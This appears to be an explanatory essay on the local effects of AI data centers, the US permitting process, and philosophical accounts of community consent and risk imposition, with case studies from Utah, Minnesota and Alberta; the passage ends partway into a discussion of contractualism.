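# AI data centers and public consent: who should decide which risks communities accept

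## What AI data centers bring to a place and who approves them

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software. AI data centers, the largest kind, hold many thousands of specialized chips that train AI models or run them for users. The industry usually gives their size in megawatts (MW), a unit of electric power, and a large one draws hundreds of megawatts. A site drawing 300 MW around the clock uses about 2.6 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 250,000 American homes. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) puts the data center share of US electricity at about 4.5% in 2024. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) gives a central estimate of 11.8% by 2030, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%.

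An AI data center serves users all over the world, but its noise, exhaust and demand on wells and power lines affect its host community, meaning the people who live close enough to bear its direct local effects. The National Association of Counties wrote in *The "Backslash Backlash"* (2026) that two years earlier a county might have thought itself lucky to attract one, but in May 2026 Gallup found that seven in ten Americans did not want one built near them. Officials disagree too. According to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, in 2026 the county commission of Box Elder, Utah, voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre data center despite local protests, citing national security among its reasons, while New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, temporarily halted new construction across the state.

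Whether residents should have the final say in such cases depends partly on how a data center affects a place and partly on what power residents already have.

### Water, noise, exhaust and land

Almost all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, and the chip fails if that heat isn't removed. A data center therefore needs a cooling plant. It usually has a standby power plant too, because customers expect it to run without interruption. Most of what neighbors notice comes from the cooling and standby power.

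Evaporating water is a cheap way to cool a data center. Other designs use much less water, but *A Question of Fit* (Kassir, 2026), a Caltech policy report, notes that some of them need substantially more electricity in hot weather, so protecting a town's aquifer may strain its grid. Kassir also argues that peak water use matters more than the yearly total. Cooling demand is highest in the hottest, driest weeks, when water supply is lowest, and a facility with modest annual use can still draw heavily then.

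National water figures need care for a similar reason. US data centers consumed about 66 billion liters of water directly in 2023, and the power plants that supplied them consumed about 800 billion liters more. Presenting the sum to a host town overstates the town's exposure, since the power plants are mostly somewhere else. A developer who quotes only an annual average understates that exposure.

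Fans, chillers and transformers hum day and night. Backup generators are louder but run only some of the time. Operators start them not only in emergencies but also for tests and maintenance, and some use them during planned outages and brief grid disturbances. Most burn diesel, which gives off nitrogen oxides and fine soot. A large campus can have enough generators for their combined exhaust to reach well past the property line, Kassir writes, and it adds to the pollution residents already breathe. How bad this is depends on distance, hours of operation and existing air quality, so total backup megawatts are a poor measure of the effect on neighbors.

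On-site power plants are a newer source of pollution. Developers who do not want to wait for the grid can generate their own electricity, and the research firm Cleanview found that a third of planned data centers would do so, mostly with gas, according to E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. On the development side, *Data Centers in New York*, an article by the law firm Cuddy & Feder, maintains that even the largest projects can bring benefits "with few environmental effects", and lists private on-site power among their attractions. The closed-loop cooling and light traffic it also lists are real advantages. On-site power benefits the grid, but it worsens the neighbors' air quality if the plant burns gas.

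The Box Elder site, more than twice the size of Manhattan, is an extreme case of land use. On an ordinary site, a community's larger loss may be the housing or factory that the same land, water and grid capacity could have served. That loss is smallest on an abandoned industrial site that has a working transmission line and that no one else wants to use.

### Electricity bills

Voters name electricity rates and blackouts more often than any other local effect, according to survey research that Kassir cites. The evidence on rates is divided because of how utilities set prices. Much of a bill pays for wires, substations and plants whose cost barely changes with use. A big new customer spreads that fixed cost over more kilowatt-hours, which lowers everyone's rate. But if the grid has no spare capacity, the utility has to buy expensive new supply to serve that customer, and rates rise.

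Watten and colleagues found the first effect in data for 2015 to 2024, estimating that a doubling of a state's data center capacity lowered residential rates by 3.5%, with a plausible range of 1.4% to 12.1%. A simple comparison of states could mislead, because developers may pick states where power was going to stay cheap anyway, so the economists used a 1947 map of the government's planned interstate highways. Fiber-optic cable tends to follow those highways, and data centers follow the cable. They argue that the map has no other connection to today's power prices once the analysis accounts for population and economic output. The size of the saving is uncertain, since the estimate is half as large for 2019 to 2024 alone and a simpler comparison within states finds almost no saving. Two of the three economists also work at the Electric Power Research Institute, a power-industry body. Still,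 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group likewise found that the states with the fastest growth in demand generally saw inflation-adjusted prices fall. However, *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, mentions a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in a set of counties after their first data center arrived.

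The second effect is visible in PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for all or part of thirteen states between New Jersey and Illinois. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) reports that the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $269.92 a year later, and has since stayed between $325 and $334, held down by a price cap. PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the charges in the last four auctions, or 46% of the total, to data centers (Utility Dive, 2026). In the December 2025 auction, $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centers came from facilities that developers had not yet built, so customers were paying for forecast demand (Utility Dive, 2026).

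Utility Dive reported that the monitor attributed 9% of PJM's wholesale power price in the first seven months of 2026, or $10.48 per megawatt-hour, to data centers. That is about one cent per kilowatt-hour, or about $9 a month for a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours, if its utility passes on the full amount. The figure excludes any effect on energy prices or transmission.

So critics exaggerate when they say that data centers have raised bills everywhere, but a developer who cites the national record to reassure New Jersey residents in 2026 has an even weaker case. Watten and colleagues caution that supply constraints could reverse their result. Regulators can also decide who bears the risk that a data center orders capacity and never uses it. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued minimum bills or long contracts for very large customers so that households do not pay for that unused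 capacity.

### Jobs and tax revenue

Most of the work a data center brings is in construction and is temporary. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives a typical build time of 12 to 18 months, and many of the workers may come from outside the area. The permanent staff is small relative to the investment. A Brookings Institution study described in The Regulatory Review found some local job growth, though less than many promoters claim, and more of it lasted where a facility needed steady support from local contractors. Kassir advises communities that want jobs to tie any concession to jobs delivered, because concessions are often granted on the basis of projections, long before anyone can count employees.

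Tax revenue is the stronger argument for hosting, but it depends on what the local government may tax. Most of a data center's value is in its servers, and some places tax only land and buildings. Google has proposed a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, Minnesota. If $1.5 billion of a facility at that price were equipment, a county that taxes all property at 1% would collect $20 million in the first year, while a county that taxes only land and buildings at the same rate would collect $5 million. Servers lose value quickly, but owners replace them every few years, which replenishes the tax base where equipment is taxed.

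Tax exemptions offset some of this. Thirty-eight states offer data centers a tax incentive, according to The Regulatory Review, and some researchers argue that the incentives cost more than the facilities bring in. In the example above, a state that waives a 6% sales tax on the servers gives up $90 million at the first purchase and more at each replacement. If the developer would have come anyway, the state gains nothing by waiving the tax. The lost revenue comes out of the state budget, while the property tax goes to one county, which helps explain how a county board and a state treasurer can disagree about the financial benefit even when both calculate it correctly.

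Kassir thinks communities with land and available power often concede too much. A developer may wait years for a grid connection, so a place that can shorten the wait offers it something worth more than a tax break.

### The approvals, in order

Suppose a developer wants to build a 300 MW data center on farmland at the edge of an American county. The details differ by state, but roughly the following parties would review the project.

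A data center must first comply with the county's zoning code, which divides land into districts and lists what owners may build in each. If the farm district does not allow data centers, the developer must ask the elected board to rezone the parcel or, where the code provides for it, to grant a special use permit. The board has wide discretion to refuse a rezoning, but it can refuse a special use permit only on criteria in the code. State law generally requires public notice and a hearing, and this process is residents' best chance to stop the project or change its terms.

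Next, planning staff or a planning commission reviews the site plan, including setbacks, drainage, roads and sound walls. They can demand changes, but they usually have to approve a plan that meets the code.

The utility must then agree to supply the power, though developers often approach it before they speak to the county. Engineers study what new lines and substations the load requires. A utility can seldom refuse a paying customer outright, but it can delay the connection. A state commission approves the rates and often the major new lines, and in some states it also controls where large users may connect. Residents can comment in the commission's proceedings, which are technical and usually take place in the state capital.

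The project then needs state environmental permits. Generators and gas turbines need an air permit, which state agencies mostly issue under the federal Clean Air Act, and a project that pumps groundwater or discharges cooling water may also need water permits. The agency can refuse a permit if emissions would break a legal limit, but not because most of the town objects.

Many projects need no federal permit. A project that fills protected wetlands needs approval from the Army Corps of Engineers, and one on federal land needs the consent of the agency that manages it. Projects then need building permits from the county and, when the work is done, a certificate of occupancy.

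Some opponents of approved data centers have sued, alleging that local governments skipped required steps. In these cases, the court decides whether officials followed the procedure and does not judge the merits of the project.

Many codes allow the same building by right on land that the county zoned for industry decades ago, which means that officials must grant the permit if the project meets the existing written rules. This removes the first and most important step, the board's vote, and there may be no hearing. An earlier board made the political decision when it adopted the code, quite possibly before anyone in the county had heard of a 300 MW data center. Only the technical permits remain, and an objection to those counts only if it bears on the technical standard. Secrecy can make this worse, because developers often bind officials with nondisclosure agreements, and residents may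 learn what the project is only after the major decisions are over. Kassir therefore urges localities to rewrite their codes before a developer appears, for instance by making data centers a conditional use that needs individual permission.

### Moratoria, vested rights and preemption

Rewriting a zoning code takes months, and a developer can file an application in the meantime. A moratorium, a temporary legal halt to approving or building a kind of project, gives a local government time to finish the new code. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* cites a count of at least one hundred such moratoria. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, reported that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction.

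The power to impose a moratorium varies by state. New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota grant it by statute. Authorities in New York and Louisiana have derived it from the general power to protect health and welfare, while Pennsylvania's supreme court has refused to. Where local governments have the power, they must normally show that they need time to study the matter or revise their rules, and must set an end date, often no more than a year away. Ypsilanti, Michigan, set a pause of 60 days. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that Independence County, Arkansas, enacted one that lasts through 2031, with no project proposed. A pause that long is hard to distinguish from a ban. Length also matters in court, because the Constitution requires compensation when government takes property. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that a temporary halt on development is not automatically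 a taking, but judges weigh each one on its facts.

A moratorium may also come too late to stop a project. A vested right protects a developer against rules that change after officials have granted permits and the developer has spent money in reliance on them. When this right begins differs by state, and a few states protect a developer from the day it files a complete application. Many local governments avoid disputes over vested rights by exempting pending applications. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium in 2026 only because it made no exception for one data center that already had approval.

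Through preemption, a higher level of government takes away a lower one's power to regulate something. West Virginia has used it to bar counties and cities from limiting large data center projects "in any way", so they cannot restrict these projects by rewriting their codes or imposing a moratorium.

### How much opposition has stopped

The most widely quoted figure is that local opposition blocked or delayed US projects worth $156 billion in 2025. According to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026), it comes from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 such projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the tracker counted 45 in the second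 quarter, worth $68 billion. Unless many projects were counted in both quarters, the half-year total of about $198 billion already exceeds the total for all of 2025.

Another tracker, Relae, counts only cancellations that follow community pushback. It found 16 in the third quarter, worth $64 billion, compared with seven in the same quarter of 2025 (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments formally denied seven of the projects, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five. In November, voters in several places decided ballot questions about data centers.

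The category "blocked or delayed" groups a canceled project with one that will open six months late, and it values both at what the developer planned to spend. Opposition is also only one cause of delay. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reported that the research firm Sightline Climate looked at 140 data centers due to open in 2026 and expected 30% to 50% of them to be delayed. The causes included power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and local resistance. The Relae cancellations are firmer evidence of what communities can do, since in 11 of the 16 cases a local government used a legal power to say no.

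## What it means for a community to consent

When a local government accepts a data center it could have refused, people naturally say the community has consented. Consent gets its moral force from dealings between individuals, and only some of that force carries over to a whole county.

### From one person to a group

Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong someone. For example, a surgeon who operates on a patient without her consent assaults her. For her consent to count, the patient must understand what the operation involves and what could go wrong, and she must agree without being forced or threatened. Her consent covers only the particular act she agreed to, so a surgeon who has permission to remove her appendix may not also remove a kidney. She must also have been able to refuse, which means the surgeon would not have operated if she had said no.

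In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguished a person's real authorization of an act from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. For example, a patient who signs a consent form without reading it has met the hospital's rules but has authorized very little.

Most of the conditions can be applied to a group. A permit that caps megawatts, water use and noise at the property line is more specific than many private contracts, and a campus that later doubles in size needs new agreement. Whether a community could refuse depends on what would have happened if its board had voted no. The information condition is harder to apply, because only a county's members can be informed, and its officials may know a great deal that residents do not. Pressure is also harder to judge. A poor county that accepts a data center because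 it has no other large employer has bad options, but the developer did not create them, and the offer may still leave the county better off. By contrast, a state government that warns the county it will build anyway, on worse terms, is making a threat.

Unlike a surgical patient, who agrees to a scar on their own body, the people who agree to a data center for a community, whether three commissioners or 5,000 voters, are never exactly the people who will hear the data center's fans.

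### Express, tacit and hypothetical consent

People give express consent by saying yes, signing or voting for something. Few residents of any host community have done that for a data center. A defender of the project may therefore appeal to tacit consent, which people give by silence or conduct, or to hypothetical consent, which they would have given if asked.

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that no one is naturally subject to another's rule, so political authority has to come from consent. To explain why governments also have authority over people who never promised to obey, he argued that anyone who owns land in a country, or merely travels on its roads, tacitly agrees to obey its laws. By the same reasoning, a family that buys a house in a county with an old industrial zone has agreed to whatever the zoning code allows there, including data centers.

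David Hume objected in 1748 that a poor peasant who cannot afford to leave has not chosen to stay. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the political philosopher A. John Simmons made the objection more exact by setting out when silence counts as consent. If the chair of a board proposes moving the next meeting to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none, the members have agreed. Their silence counts because they know they are being asked to agree, have an easy way to object and a definite period in which to do so, know when that period ends, and will not suffer badly for objecting. Simmons concluded that merely living in a country does not meet these conditions, since most residents never face a moment when staying counts as a choice.

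The same conditions work well as a checklist for zoning. If residents receive a mailed notice that names the project, gives its size and sets a deadline for objections, their silence comes fairly close to tacit consent. It does not if the notice calls the project "light industrial", and by-right approval may give residents no occasion to object. Staying in the area is weak evidence of consent, because moving away would mean giving up their homes.

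Hypothetical consent is weaker still, as when a planner argues that residents would welcome the project if they understood the tax revenue. Ronald Dworkin objected to this type of argument in 1973 on the grounds that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. If reasonable people would have agreed to the terms, that may be evidence that the terms are fair. Doctors rely on something like hypothetical consent when a patient arrives unconscious, but officials can ask a town's residents.

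### Consultation, acquiescence and the social license

In a consultation, officials or developers ask for people's views but remain free to disregard them. *AI backlash is brewing* (Institute for Human Rights and Business, 2026) argues that communities facing data centers often report being consulted by companies but rarely feel heard, because the companies gather information without sharing power. A good consultation can improve a project and supply the information that consent requires, but it does not give anyone the ability to refuse the project.

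People acquiesce when they stop resisting, and they may do so because they are tired, cannot afford a lawyer or think the outcome is already fixed. Officials can therefore learn little from a quiet hearing about whether residents approve.

*Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate* (Verhulst and Chwalisz, 2026) describes a social license as informal acceptance by the people who live with a project's consequences. It depends on trust and on a balance of benefits and drawbacks that those people find acceptable, and they can withdraw it at any time. The paper traces the idea to the 1990s, when mining and energy companies began to recognize that communities could obstruct fully legal projects.

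Verhulst and Chwalisz are right that a permit does not give a project the community's acceptance. But nobody issues a social license, and there is no agreed test for whether a project has one, so a company is likely to infer it from the absence of costly opposition. By that measure, a poor community that cannot organize appears to accept a project, while fifty determined people with a good lawyer can make it appear rejected even if thousands of their neighbors accept it. The idea of a social license is therefore more useful for predicting opposition than for deciding whether a community agreed.

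### The neighbor who voted no

Suppose a township of 1,000 voters approves a data center by 700 to 300. Most supporters live miles from the site and expect lower property taxes, while most people who live beside it voted no. A person who consents waives a claim of their own. The 700 can waive their own claims against noise, but not the claim of a woman who lives next to the chillers, just as they could not consent to surgery on her behalf. Robert Paul Wolff drew a radical conclusion from this problem in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), arguing that majority rule is incompatible with the autonomy of the people it outvotes.

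Locke argued that everyone consents to join a political community and, by joining, agrees to accept the majority's decisions, since a body that needed unanimity for everything could hardly act. On this account, the neighbor's obligation depends on her consent to join, but Simmons argued that most people never gave that consent.

A better reply appeals to fairness instead of consent. People who share a place disagree about what to do with it, and someone's view has to prevail. Even under a unanimity rule, one objector can impose the status quo on 999 people who may need the revenue for a school. Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), argues that a democratic decision binds the losing side because everyone had an equal say, and that a loser who defies it puts her own judgment above everyone else's. On this view, the woman beside the chillers has not consented, but she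 has good reason to accept the result.

That argument is harder to apply in the township, however. Christiano holds that an equal say is fair where people have roughly equal stakes, and that a majority loses its authority when it violates basic rights. A vote on a library tax that everyone pays meets the first requirement, but a vote on a data center may not, because a few households get most of the noise and everyone else gets most of the money. How much risk a majority may impose on people who refused it also depends on how serious the danger is, not only on the vote count. Outvoted residents also keep some claims they would have given up by consenting. A person who agreed to a certain level of noise has no complaint when she hears it, while an outvoted neighbor can still ask for sound walls or compensation.

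Community consent is therefore better understood as authorization a community gives through a fair procedure than as the sum of its members' consent. How much weight that authorization carries depends on how good the procedure was.

### Who could say yes for Box Elder County

About 1,100 people filled a fairgrounds building on May 4, 2026, when the Box Elder commission met to vote on the Stratos project. Kevin O'Leary, a celebrity investor, wanted to build a data center campus and a gas-fired power plant. Cabrera (2026) reported that after repeated jeering, the three commissioners went to a small room away from the public and approved two resolutions.

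In state law, the term for one of those votes is "consent." The project's public sponsor was the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state body that promotes development with a military element. Under the Utah Code, MIDA can include private land in a project area outside city limits only if the landowner consents and the county's legislative body passes a resolution of consent.

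The commissioners had a good claim to speak for the county, since voters had elected them and someone has to be able to sign on its behalf. But residents had chosen them to run the county in general, before anyone there had heard of Stratos. Voters could also punish the decision afterward, and two of the three commissioners, Lee Perry and Boyd Bingham, lost their Republican primaries in June. KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers* names the controversy as a factor.

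Later officials cannot take back the county's consent, because the Utah Code makes it irrevocable. The reason is that MIDA may sign contracts and issue bonds in reliance on the county's resolution, and lenders would be wary if new officials could withdraw it after the next election. Programs that seek volunteer hosts for nuclear waste face the same problem and set a point after which a community can no longer withdraw. But if voters cannot reverse a decision by electing new officials, the procedure for making it has to be better.

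The process in Box Elder was hurried. KUER's *Box Elder's commissioners felt their hands were tied on the data center* (2026) reports that O'Leary was in talks with Utah officials, including the governor, as early as January 8. Perry recalled that the commissioners had heard only rumors until about the end of March. Carlisle's *County commissioners had two meetings about Stratos data center* (2026) reports that they then met twice about the project before the public heard of it. Perry told KUER that the process was rushed and that he did not like it.

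Perry defended the vote by arguing that the county could not have stopped the project. The land was private, came with water rights and had no zoning. Without MIDA, he said, the developer could have taken building plans to a county official, who would have had 21 days to decide and could have rejected them only on safety grounds. By voting yes, the commissioners got fire trucks, emergency services, a larger share of tax revenue and what Perry called "a seat at the table". If he was right, their vote was a sensible bargain rather than consent, because a refusal would have changed little except the terms.

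The county may not have been so powerless. In June the same commission imposed a 180-day moratorium on data centers. In December, KSL reports, it zoned the county's remaining unzoned land and banned data centers that need 10 MW or more. Both measures exempted Stratos. Perry had said that the developer could file building plans, not that it had filed them, so the commissioners might have tried a moratorium in April, though a court might have struck it down. If the county did have that option, the commissioners voted mistakenly believing they had no choice, and the consent fails for lack of information instead.

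Residents had more influence outside the vote than through it. Many paid a $15 fee to file comments against a transfer of 1,900 acre-feet of water to the project, and in June the developer cut its plans in half, according to Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026). Opponents also petitioned for a referendum, but the county refused. The county argues that the resolutions were administrative acts, which Utah voters cannot overturn by petition, according to KSL's *O'Leary Digital, Box Elder County press court to dismiss data center foes' lawsuit*. The opponents' appeal was still before a state judge in September, according to Banta's *A fight over one word* (2026).

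### Nondisclosure agreements in Hermantown

Perry complained that the county learned too late. In Hermantown, Minnesota, the city knew early but residents learned late, partly because of a nondisclosure agreement. Tran (2026) notes in *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* that technology companies sign such agreements with utilities as well as officials, and that the agreements can cover water use, power demand and siting plans.

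City officials were discussing the Hermantown project with Mortenson, a construction firm, by September 2024. The local press first reported that it would be a data center a year later, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *50-foot-tall buildings, noise levels among details revealed in new filings for Hermantown*. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *A massive development is proposed for a northeastern Minnesota city* (2025) describes how, in the meantime, homeowners received letters asking whether they would sell, while officials who had signed an agreement with Mortenson would not say what was planned. In October 2025 the city council heard hours of public comment and voted 4–0 to rezone more than 200 acres. FOX 9's *Hermantown City Council moves forward with controversial data center* notes that the company behind the project had still not been publicly identified. The public learned in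 March 2026 that it was Google.

Officials said they were giving the developer privacy to find out whether the project was viable, and GovTech reported a common belief that no data center would be possible without such secrecy. Developers have real commercial reasons for it, since landowners raise their prices when they know a rich company is buying, and many early plans come to nothing. Early confidentiality is compatible with consent if it ends long before officials make a binding decision. In Hermantown, the city had more than a year to consider the project, but residents learned what it was only weeks before the rezoning vote.

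Residents mainly need to know a project's power demand, water use, generators and noise. The company's name matters too, because a promise to limit noise for thirty years is only as reliable as the company that makes it, and residents can look up how that company has behaved elsewhere. According to MPR News' *Lawsuit alleges Hermantown kept public in dark over data center proposal* (2025), an environmental group and local residents allege in a lawsuit that the city's environmental review did not describe the project as a data center. If so, the omission was worse than withholding a company's name, because anyone who relied on the review did not know what the project was and so could not have agreed to it.

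Nondisclosure agreements also damage representation. Representatives often know things that voters do not, and legislators who oversee the military have to, but a county commissioner who may not mention a project cannot ask constituents what they think of it. Three elected commissioners of St. Louis County, which includes Hermantown, signed agreements with Mortenson. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *St. Louis County leaders blasted for signing data center-related NDAs* (2025) reported that when a colleague, Ashley Grimm, moved to discuss a ban on such agreements, no one seconded the motion.

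Late information was still useful. Two days after the rezoning vote, MPR News reported that the city had paused the project's permits because of a petition for further environmental review. In March 2026, a Minnesota House committee passed a bipartisan bill to limit local officials' use of nondisclosure agreements, according to the League of Minnesota Cities' *Lawmakers Consider Limits on Local Government Use of Nondisclosure Agreements*.

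### Free, prior and informed consent

For Indigenous peoples, international standards set out several of these conditions explicitly. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) calls on states to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" free and informed consent prior to approving a project that affects a people's lands. "Free" means without coercion, and "prior" means while a refusal can still affect the decision. Indigenous peoples' claim has a different basis from an ordinary town's, because they governed themselves before the surrounding state existed and many have treaties with it. Their consent is therefore closer to an agreement between governments than to a comment at a zoning hearing.

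Lawyers disagree about whether the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives those peoples a veto. Under its general provision, governments must consult "in order to obtain" consent, but the wording leaves open what happens if honest negotiations fail. The declaration requires consent outright on some matters, such as relocating a people or storing hazardous materials on its land. James Anaya, then the UN special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, wrote in 2009 that the general provision does not confer a veto, but that a significant, direct impact on a people's life or territory creates a strong presumption against going ahead without its consent. Critics answer that if a government can proceed after a people refuses, it did not need that people's consent. They are right about what consent means, but a presumption still gives a refusal more force than it would have under a duty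 only to consult.

Canadian law mostly requires consultation. In *Haida Nation* (2004) the Supreme Court of Canada held that governments must consult when a decision might harm Aboriginal rights, and more deeply where the claim is strong and the potential harm serious. The court also held that this duty gives a nation no veto while its claim is unproven. A 2005 ruling applied the duty to land covered by Treaty 8, an 1899 agreement that lets the government "take up" tracts for settlement, mining and other purposes. Where a nation has proved title to land, a 2014 ruling requires the government to get the nation's consent or justify the intrusion.

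Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, a party to Treaty 8, has invoked free, prior and informed consent against another of O'Leary's projects, Wonder Valley, a $70 billion data center campus planned for northwestern Alberta on land that the Nation regards as part of its territory. Its leaders said in the Nation's *First Nation Questions Lack of Consultation for Alberta AI Data Centre* (2025) that they had learned of the project from a press release and that the treaty requires their consent to anything on this scale.

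The legal dispute began over a water license. In April 2025 Alberta allowed the Municipal District of Greenview, the local government, to take up to six million cubic meters a year from the Smoky River, near the Nation's reserve. Fasken's *Dispute Over AI Data Centre Water Rights Continues After Alberta Court Decides* (2026) explains that a provincial office had decided that the amount did not trigger the duty to consult. According to Walker's *O'Leary Digital appeal adds new front to Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation's water license challenge* (2026), the Nation did not see that decision until more than a year later, after a disclosure order. Walker also reports from the court record that in February 2025, four days after Greenview applied for the license, a provincial minister told the Nation that no one had applied.

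In August 2026 a judge refused O'Leary Digital's request to throw out the Nation's case. The company had argued that the Nation should have served it with the legal papers, but redactions left only five of 59 pages readable in the contract it offered as proof of its interest. *O'Leary Data Centre Megaproject Faces Two New Applications for Judicial Reviews* (MacPherson, 2026) reports that the Nation has since challenged two more provincial decisions. The water case is due for a hearing in December.

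Although the Nation demands consent, the court will consider only whether Alberta breached its duty to consult. If the Nation wins, Alberta may have to consult it properly and could then issue the license again over its objection. A local vote would not resolve the dispute either. Greenview holds the license and has agreed to sell land to the developer, so one local government has in effect said yes. The Nation makes its claim as a treaty partner, and a majority of Greenview's voters has no authority to consent for it.

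## When it is permissible to expose people to risks they did not accept

Philosophers use the term risk imposition for exposing people to a chance of harm they have not agreed to bear. It can't always be wrong, because almost everything people do imposes some risk on others. A driver might hit a stranger's child, and a household that burns coal adds slightly to its neighbors' chance of lung disease. Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that if everyone could veto every such risk, society would come to a standstill. But if consent never mattered, it would be permissible for a company to endanger a few families whenever enough other people gained from it.

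### Two plants with the same expected deaths

Suppose a county must choose between two power plants that differ only in where their exhaust goes. The "town plant" gives each of 50,000 townspeople a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying from its exhaust. The "street plant" gives each of 50 people on a single street a one-in-a-thousand chance. Either plant causes 0.05 expected deaths a year, or one death every twenty years on average. Over twenty years, the town plant exposes each townsperson to a 1 in 50,000 risk of death, while the street plant exposes each resident of the street to a risk of about 1 in 50.

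In a cost-benefit analysis, an economist adds up everyone's gains and losses in money and approves the project if the gains are larger. US agencies value preventing one expected death at roughly $13 million, so the exhaust of either plant counts as a cost of about $650,000 a year. By this test, the two plants rank equally, and either is acceptable if its other net benefits exceed that amount.

A good defense of this method is that a regulator who applies it to thousands of decisions will prevent more deaths with the same money than one who doesn't, and most people will benefit from some of those decisions. Hansson grants that it suits matters such as car safety equipment, where there are enough cases for chance to even out, but he objects that it ignores who gains and who loses. In his example, a polluting factory in Sweden brings the whole country economic benefits that exceed its total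 health risks, but the neighbors bear all of those risks and get only a small share of the benefits.

### Nozick on compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick described a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. He then asked why a society should not let people cross it without consent if they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off.

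One reason Nozick gave for requiring consent, rather than only compensation afterward, was fear. If a man tells you that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will spend the month afraid. Other people who live under a rule that allows this will be afraid too, and no one will compensate them. Another reason was that people who can refuse an offer can bargain for a share of the gain, while those who are only compensated afterward get the bare minimum. He also recognized that consent is sometimes unobtainable, because no one can tell in advance who the victim will be, or because finding and negotiating with everyone would cost more than the activity is worth.

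Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm still violates a right, and admitted that the natural-rights tradition has no principled answer. He couldn't simply ignore small expected harms, because in that tradition stealing even a penny violates a right. He listed three ways to treat a risky act. Society can prohibit it, permit it if the risk-taker compensates the people who are actually harmed, or permit it if the risk-taker compensates everyone exposed to the risk, including those who are not harmed.

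At $13 million per expected death, compensating everyone would cost $13 a year for each townsperson and $13,000 for each resident of the street. Nozick gave no formula for choosing among the three treatments, but his reasons favor the town plant. A one-in-a-million risk frightens few people, and negotiating with 50,000 of them over $13 each would be far too expensive. The owner of the street plant can knock on 50 doors, and the residents have good reason to be afraid, so the owner should get their agreement first.

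But paying only the people who are harmed works badly for air pollution. Hansson describes a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 exposed people from 10% to 10.5%. No one can tell which patients it made ill, and the increase is too small to distinguish from chance. The town plant would cause about one extra death in twenty years, a period in which roughly 9,000 out of 50,000 Americans would die anyway. Because no one could trace that death to the plant, its owner could promise generous compensation to every victim and never have to pay it.

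Nozick's separate discussion of pollution offers a way around this. He argued that society should permit a polluting activity only if its benefits exceed its costs, and that the people who benefit should actually compensate those who bear the pollution. In his example of airport noise, airlines would pay to soundproof nearby houses and then compensate for any remaining loss in the houses' value. A polluter can pay for equipment that reduces pollution without anyone having to prove whom it harmed.

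### Hansson's fair system of risk-taking

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others and asks what can override it. He rejects the cost-benefit view that a larger benefit to anyone is enough. But it would be too strict to require every risk to benefit the person exposed to it, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's car trip. He therefore allows people to trade risks, so that each person puts up with other people's driving in return for being allowed to drive.

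People can also trade different kinds of risk. You may live near a factory whose products you never use, while someone far away breathes fumes from a factory that makes products you do use. A system of such trades can still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while an upper class lives safely and gains a great deal. His final rule permits exposing a person to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

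The town plant passes this test more easily. A one-in-a-million risk resembles the risks that townspeople already impose on one another, and they probably get something in return. Very few benefits would make up for a 1-in-50 chance of death over twenty years. But no one has a veto under this rule. A plant can open over a resident's objection without wronging them if they receive a fair share from a fair system.

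The rule's weakness is that Hansson leaves the meaning of "equitable" for later work. His reluctance to concentrate risk can also lead to more deaths. In another of his examples, a repairman can stop a gas leak but has a 90% chance of dying. The alternative is to vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbors a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker may refuse to send the repairman, although venting would kill ten people on average. Accepting that many deaths to be fair to one man is hard to defend, and would be even harder to defend if he volunteered.

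### Contractualism before and after the harm

According to contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one death. Contractualists disagree about risk because an objection can look weak before the harm occurs and very strong afterward.

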